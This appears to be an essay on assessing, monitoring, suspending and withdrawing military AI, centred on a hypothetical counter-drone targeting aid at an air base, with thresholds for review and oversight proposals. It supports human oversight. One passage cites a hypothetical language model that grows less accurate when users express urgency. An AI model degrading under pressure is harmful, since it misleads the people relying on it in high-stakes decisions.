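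No assessment before the war could have examined the standby procedure, because commanders invented it during the war. But before the units adopted the procedure, somebody could have spent an hour working through what "ready" meant for a battery in automatic mode.

### Replaying past accidents

One way to judge a proposed safeguard is to ask whether it would have changed the outcome of past accidents. The Patriot shootdowns show that this method can mislead, because it holds everything else constant and so misses how the safeguard changes people's behaviour. Keeping launchers on standby looks like an excellent safeguard when tested against the Tornado shootdown, since the crew would have needed an extra step to fire and might have used the time to reconsider. But launchers were on standby before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, and the safeguard had changed how people gave orders.

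Replays also leave out the occasions when the safeguard would have done harm. A rule that crews must wait 30 seconds would probably have saved the Tornado, but the same wait could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. To judge the rule fairly, an analyst has to replay the other nine or ten engagements, which most accident reports don't include.

Ding's study partly avoids this by including a success. Alongside the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain accidents, it examines the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, for which the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. The number of flights overwhelmed the software, and the team fixed it within 12 hours using reports from the people who depended on it. Ding argues that this close contact between developers and users reduces accidents. The comparison supports the argument,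 but a fault in the Kabul software might have sent a plane to the wrong airport, a much less serious error than shooting down an airliner. Four cases can show that a safeguard addresses a real cause, but not what share of accidents it would prevent at a base.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that the effects of a technology are hard to manage because people don't know what they will be early on, when the technology is still easy to change. By the time people know, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

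Military purchasing makes this problem worse. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70% to 90% of decisions relevant to safety are made at the concept stage, before operators have anything to try. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis system in the 1970s who had served in combat with its predecessors, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, despite screaming at his boss about it. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Without the feature Jaffe wanted, crews had to compare altitudes to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the crew of the Vincennes got it wrong.

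Jaffe's case shows only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because somebody did know early. Hawley describes the other half, the difficulty of foreseeing problems early. He writes that human factors specialists are better at telling designers how to avoid errors once a prototype exists than while developers are still building the system. But the Pentagon usually leaves serious evaluation until development is nearly complete. Hawley tested an early Patriot console so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Soldiers got the console anyway because the Army had already paid for it.

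Software is cheaper to change than a ship, and the Kabul team shows how quickly developers can change it if they still have the staff and the contract and can still talk to the users. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The air base could rent the aid for a year, keep enough guards trained to manage without it, and delay connecting the gun. All of this costs money, and keeping those guards will seem wasteful as long as the aid works.

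### How accurate past predictions have been

Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements tested their predictions against what happened. It scored the predictions that were precise enough to check, on a scale where 100% would be a perfect match. The average was 44%, and it was 33% where the real impact was worse than predicted. Those predictions concerned the physical environment, whereas an assessment of human interaction with AI must also predict how people will adapt to the system, for example by learning to ignore its alarms.

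It is unconfirmed whether any armed force has compared its predictions about human-AI interaction with what later happened, so nobody can attach an accuracy figure to a defence assessment. The closest example of a prediction being checked this way is Hawley's 1992 paper, which applied research on automation to air defence and warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist from the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That is impressive, but the Army published a version only in 2005, and the specialist already knew the outcome when judging the paper. Hawley himself thinks specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting when they will happen or how many there will be.

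The British rating scale asks for likelihood as well as severity, so it depends on the weaker skill.

Many predictions in an impact assessment can't be scored because no outcome would prove them wrong. "The aid may increase workload" is one example. "After six months, operators will approve fewer than 15% of false alerts on night shifts" could turn out false, and a base that made ten such predictions would learn something about how accurate its assessors are. Scoring them takes some care, because a good warning can prevent the harm it describes. If the team predicts delayed ambulances and the base prevents the delays by giving drivers a gate code, the prediction will be wrong because the assessment worked.

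### How much is foreseeable anyway

Defenders of advance assessment can reply that most of this uncertainty comes from assessing too much at once. They can argue that much becomes foreseeable if the system's use is narrow, its mode is cautious, and assessors study earlier accidents.

Assessors can test a new targeting aid for problems known from past cases without having to predict the future. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) finds recurring errors in mistaken attacks: people overlook signs of civilians, or mistake civilians for combatants. The hospitals hit by American forces in Afghanistan and Saudi-led forces in Yemen were on no-strike lists. A coloured marking on a roof may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor.

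Consequences are also easier to predict when a system's use is narrow because, as Wood and colleagues note, the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself. Patriot shows the danger of overlooking context. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar was a threat. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley blames the Army for never fully grasping the difference.

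The case for cautious modes is weaker, because people don't stay in them. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance said not to use automatic mode. In 1991, Iraqi ballistic missiles left operators too little time to use any other mode, so they switched to automatic. Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and it reduced the training and experience of its crews. The drone aid's advise mode is likewise safe only until drones start getting through and operators switch modes. A base that wants the limit to last should buy the aid without a connection to the gun, so that going further would require a new purchase.

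A cautious mode does not stop an operator from trusting a false alert either, but it makes the result more likely to be a closed road than a dead pilot. Its main value is that it also limits the damage from mistakes nobody foresaw.

Knowing the kinds of error in advance doesn't guarantee that an organisation will stop making them. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script, and that Patriot operators were still moving to other jobs before they had become truly proficient. A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may be another example, but it proves nothing yet because accounts of the cause differ. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril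 of AI* reports a general consensus that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot was responsible, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that it was a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

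## Reassessing after deployment

The drone aid's approval relied on predictions, such as a forecast of about four wrong shots a month, that the base can check only once the aid is in use. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life, so someone at the air base has to notice when the assessment is no longer accurate.

### What should reopen the assessment

| Change | At the air base | What to check again |
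|---|---|---|
| New mission | An intelligence unit starts using stored alerts | Who else a false alert can hurt |
| New region | The aid moves to a base beside a harbour | Local birds, aircraft and neighbours |
| New user group | Reservists take over the night shift | Approval rates and training |
| New mode | The commander unlocks act on approval | Function allocation and the risk rating |
| New model version | The supplier retrains the aid to detect a new drone | Detection of old and new drones, and operators' response |
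| Incident or near miss | An operator rejects an alert for a glider at the last moment | Whether other shifts would have caught it |
| Change in the adversary | Attackers switch to drones that look like hobby models | Missed drones and wrong rejections |

American and British rules already cover most of these rows. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which CDAO quotes in its toolkit, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. British teams must re-examine how people control a system and who is accountable for it whenever the context of use changes. If the aid passes to another defence organisation, that organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk.

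A supplier could still release ten updates, each too small to need a review, that together turn the aid into a different product. The base can guard against this by comparing every update with the version it last assessed, rather than with the previous release.

After an update, British teams must test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities. They must also involve users in the testing. This will be difficult at the pace that defence leaders now want. Under its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In June, British leaders promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) to make the most capable models available as soon as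 possible. They also plan to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, to explore ways of rapidly evaluating any model. A rapid test could show whether a model still recognises a drone, but it could miss changes in how operators use the model, because new habits may take weeks to form.

Some changes happen gradually, as operators' skills fade and people find new uses for the system. CDAO therefore recommends repeating harm, impact and risk assessments on a regular schedule, and watching for lost skills, misuse and unplanned uses between assessments.

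### What to record, and who reviews it

For each alert, the base should record:

- the time, the active mode, the software version and the number of operators on shift
- what the aid detected and how sure it was
- whether the operator approved, rejected or overrode it
- how long the operator took, and whether they opened the camera view and the flight list
- what the object turned out to be, or "unknown"
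- any road closure, complaint or near miss that followed.

The time operators take to approve fire can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. If checking the camera and flight list takes 40 seconds, an operator who approves after five seconds can't have done both. Overrides are harder to interpret, because fewer of them could mean that the aid has improved or that operators have stopped checking it.

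The base has little established method to copy. In 2025, NIST, the American standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment and concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. British policy requires teams to monitor both performance and the operating environment at an "appropriate" rate, but doesn't give a number. Australia's civil government standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, requires agencies to monitor performance against measures defined in advance. This is a good rule for defence too, because a base that chooses its measures after a month of poor results can choose ones that make the system look better.

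A shift supervisor could read the log weekly, and a safety officer from outside the operators' chain of command could review it monthly. Serious findings should go to whoever approved the aid. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the ministry's 2026 handbook for people who work on AI sets out how development teams can escalate problems to senior officials. The handbook also provides templates for "system cards", which record a system's risks and setting and are updated over time. The base could enter each change there, so that the next crew doesn't rely on an old description.

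Operators will report a near miss only if they trust how the report will be handled. The base can keep these reports away from promotion boards and tell whoever filed one what changed as a result. CDAO asks American teams to add near misses to a shared repository so that teams on other projects can learn from them, but the reporting pages can be reached only from a Pentagon network, so an ambulance driver can't use them.

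To complain, people outside the base need a telephone number and a named contact, and they need a reply. They shouldn't have to know that AI was involved, because a driver stuck at a barrier can't tell. Staff can match the time of the complaint to the log. The British directive leaves the details of redress to an internal policy that the published version doesn't name, so the base would have to tell residents how to complain.

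### When nine wrong approvals should prompt a review

The number of wrong approvals will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed, so the base needs to know what number would be surprising. If they occur independently at an average of four a month, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k in one month:

P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The chances of every number from zero to eight add up to about 98%. Nine or more would therefore occur by chance in only about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years, so nine should prompt a review.

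The same calculation shows how well that threshold detects a real change.

| True average of wrong approvals a month | Chance of nine or more in a month |
|---|---|
| 4, as expected | 2% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 10, as with rushed operators | 67% |

A change as large as the one from careful to rushed operators would probably show up within two months. A rise from four to six would take more than six months to detect on average, and the supplier may have changed the software again by then. Lowering the threshold to seven would catch the rushed operators in 87% of months, but it would also raise a false alarm about once every nine months. The base could take a quick look at the log at seven and carry out a full review at nine. A single shot at a crewed aircraft should prompt an immediate review.

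The threshold also depends on the number of false alerts. If a spring migration doubles them to about 78 a month and operators still approve 10%, the base should expect about eight wrong approvals a month and would see nine or more in about 40% of such months. A review would still be worthwhile because the base would be shooting at twice as many harmless objects, but retraining the operators would be the wrong remedy.

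A more serious weakness is that the log counts wrong approvals only if someone investigates them, so a base that investigates less will look safer. Suppose rushed operators make ten wrong approvals a month, but the base identifies only half of them. The log will show about five, and the count will reach nine in only 7% of months.

With careful operators, the base fires at about 22 objects a month, few enough for staff to investigate each one by checking the video, looking for wreckage and telephoning the flying club. They should list unidentified objects separately and not assume they were hostile. They should also check a sample of rejected alerts, because a real drone that an operator wrongly rejects leaves no wreckage unless it hits something.

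### The Asser Institute's proposal

Some failures come from faults that were present from the start but that people could only discover later, as in Kwik's hypothetical case of drones confused by a clothing pattern. Rules that require a new review only when a system or its use changes would miss these faults. Britain repeats its legal review of a weapon after any change in use or capability, and Australia does so after modifications. Belgium's rule, which Kwik also cites, suits this problem better because relevant new information is enough to reopen a review.

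Kwik's proposal for "iterative assessment", published by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable and aims to prevent the next one. It works as follows:

1. Legal reviewers approve the system provisionally, on the evidence they have.
2. Units that use it look for harm to civilians after each operation, without waiting for complaints.
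3. They share their findings with other units using the same system and with their superiors.
4. Commanders act on the warning immediately, before anyone knows the exact cause.
5. Reviewers use the findings to confirm, restrict or withdraw the approval.

The third step matters most in the drone case. Each platoon sees one mistake and blames it on bad luck, so the pattern appears only when somebody combines the reports.

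For the fourth step, Kwik advises acting on the broadest plausible explanation. A commander who knows only that the drones have hit local civilians could stop using them, use them only after surveillance has found no civilians nearby, or keep them for defence where no civilians are present. Flying them whenever nobody in sight wears distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because it relies on a guess that the clothing caused the errors. If the air base shot at two gliders, its staff should suspect a problem with slow aircraft in general until they have evidence that only gliders are affected.

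Finding the cause may not be enough to restore confidence. In Kwik's other case, a language model became less accurate when officers expressed urgency. The force could ban words such as "faster" from requests, but a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation, so Kwik recommends retiring it and testing it extensively.

Kwik presents all this as best practice, not existing law. Kwik also concedes that formal reviews would probably take longer than the month in which both imagined disasters unfold, so commanders have to act in the meantime.

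### TNO's feedback loop

The Dutch research institute TNO has a broader proposal. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, connect four loops that run at different speeds:

1. **Governance.** Lawmakers and officials set the rules and permitted uses, then revise them in the light of experience.
2. **Design.** Users, lawyers, engineers and others decide what the people and the AI will each do, and turn legal and ethical aims into requirements.
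3. **Development.** Engineers build the system, the organisation trains its people, and both test the result. If a requirement proves unworkable, developers take it back to the designers and don't settle the ethical question themselves.
4. **Operation.** The force decides whether to use the system, configures it for the task, uses it and reports what happened.

Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones, and experience in the faster loops can lead to changes in the slower ones. The chapter's example is a remotely activated gun that guards the gate of an urban base against car bombs. Legal review shapes the controls and the training. Once the gun is in service, incidents may lead to new training, a different design or even different ethical guidelines.

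Configuration is the most useful step for the air base, and Heijnen and colleagues consider it neglected. Even an approved system needs to be configured for each deployment. Before a shift, the crew could update the flight list, choose the mode and narrow the gun's firing arc if the flying club has an event. This doesn't change the software, but it may prevent more harm than a software update would.

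The proposal is less specific about what should start the process, and has no equivalent of the nine wrong approvals. It acknowledges a lack of methods for configuration. It also warns that outside participants may lack time and money, or may fear that taking part will compromise their independence. A residents' group, for example, could reasonably worry that the base would present the group's attendance at a meeting as consent.

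### How much British policy already requires

| Task | Kwik | TNO | British directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess an unchanged system when a hidden fault appears | Central aim | Part of every loop | Required "as necessary" |
| Look for harm after use | After each operation, with a focus on civilians | Through incidents and experience | Monitoring strategy required where harm may arise |
| Warn others who use the system | Directly between units, and upwards | Between loops | Each organisation must have a way to capture risks from other AI projects |
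| Prepare for each deployment | Commander takes precautions | Separate configuration step | Approved operating context, with monitoring of the environment |
| Stop using it | Commander acts at once | Users may decide not to deploy it | Out of use if behaviour is unacceptable, until review at the appropriate level |

British policy already contains most of both proposals. Kwik mainly adds speed and direct contact between units. Under the directive, a warning from one air base could go up to a senior officer, across to another organisation and down to a second base, which might shoot at a glider before the warning arrives. TNO adds a defined point before each deployment when someone has to ask whether the approved system suits current conditions.

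### Someone is harmed first

All these methods rely partly on evidence from harm, so somebody has to be harmed before others can benefit from what is learned. Learning from near misses reduces this harm, and so does releasing the system in stages. Suppose a fault injures one person per base each month and takes a month to discover. If ten bases install the system together, ten people are injured, but if one base installs it first, only one person is.

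Staged release is much less effective for rare faults. A fault that appears once in ten years at each base has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a three-month trial at one base. Choosing the first base is also difficult, because a remote site puts fewer neighbours at risk but a trial there will reveal almost nothing about ambulances.

A short campaign may end before enough evidence builds up. In ten days, the base would expect only one or two wrong approvals. Five would be a suitable threshold, since chance alone would produce that many only about 1% of the time. But rushed operators would reach it in only about a quarter of such campaigns, so the base would do better to review every wrong shot as it happens.

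Secrecy also weakens the loop by separating records that people need to compare. An ally with the same aid may not be allowed to see the log, and the supplier may not be allowed to take recordings away. The base could still share a short warning, such as "false alerts for slow aircraft in low sun", without revealing where its sensors are, though even the warning could help an attacker.

Operational pressure is probably the hardest obstacle, because the rush that causes mistakes also leaves no time to study them. Research that Kwik cites found that American assessments after strikes lacked resources, often relied on incomplete data and rarely covered the effect on civilians. The pressure to move quickly is particularly strong for counter-drone systems. In October, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported a spokesperson for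 the American counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, wrote that guidance Hegseth reissued in November aims to reform the lengthy approval process for such weapons. Faster approval leaves more faults to be found through monitoring. The British letter of June 2026 also urges speed, but it promises to include AI in all major exercises and to record the lessons systematically, which would let forces find some faults before a war.

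### Suspending and withdrawing the aid

The base can estimate how many deaths switching off a faulty aid might cause. Suppose guards would stop 18 of the 20 hostile drones a month with the aid and 12 without it. At the earlier illustrative odds of one death per 100 drones that get through, the extra six would cause an expected 0.06 deaths a month on the base. Of ten wrong shots a month, an expected 0.01 would be at a crewed aircraft. Even someone who gives much more weight to deaths from the base's own fire might hesitate to switch the aid off.

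The base doesn't have to choose between full use and none. It can arrange for the aid to return automatically to the advise mode if any of these happens:

- the base fires at a crewed aircraft
- wrong approvals reach nine in a month
- the flight list is out of date
- the software is a version that nobody has assessed.

The guards would still get the warnings, but the gun would again need a crew and the commander's order. With an automatic rule, a tired officer also doesn't have to argue for suspension during an attack. But attackers who learned the rule could send harmless decoys until the ninth wrong shot locked the firing modes. The commander therefore needs the power to unlock them for a fixed number of hours, with a recorded reason, and someone outside the base should review each use.

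Automatic suspension responds only to what the base can detect at the time, so it misses a wrong shot that nobody has investigated. It also can't undo the first shot at a pilot.

Teams also need a plan for withdrawing a system permanently. CDAO asks them to set in advance the conditions under which the system will automatically retire, and to decide what happens to its equipment, software and data. The air base should keep the logs in case someone later asks why the gun fired. It should also tell every unit that received the system's alerts which alerts were false. Otherwise, a household could remain under suspicion because of a false alert from a system the base no longer uses.
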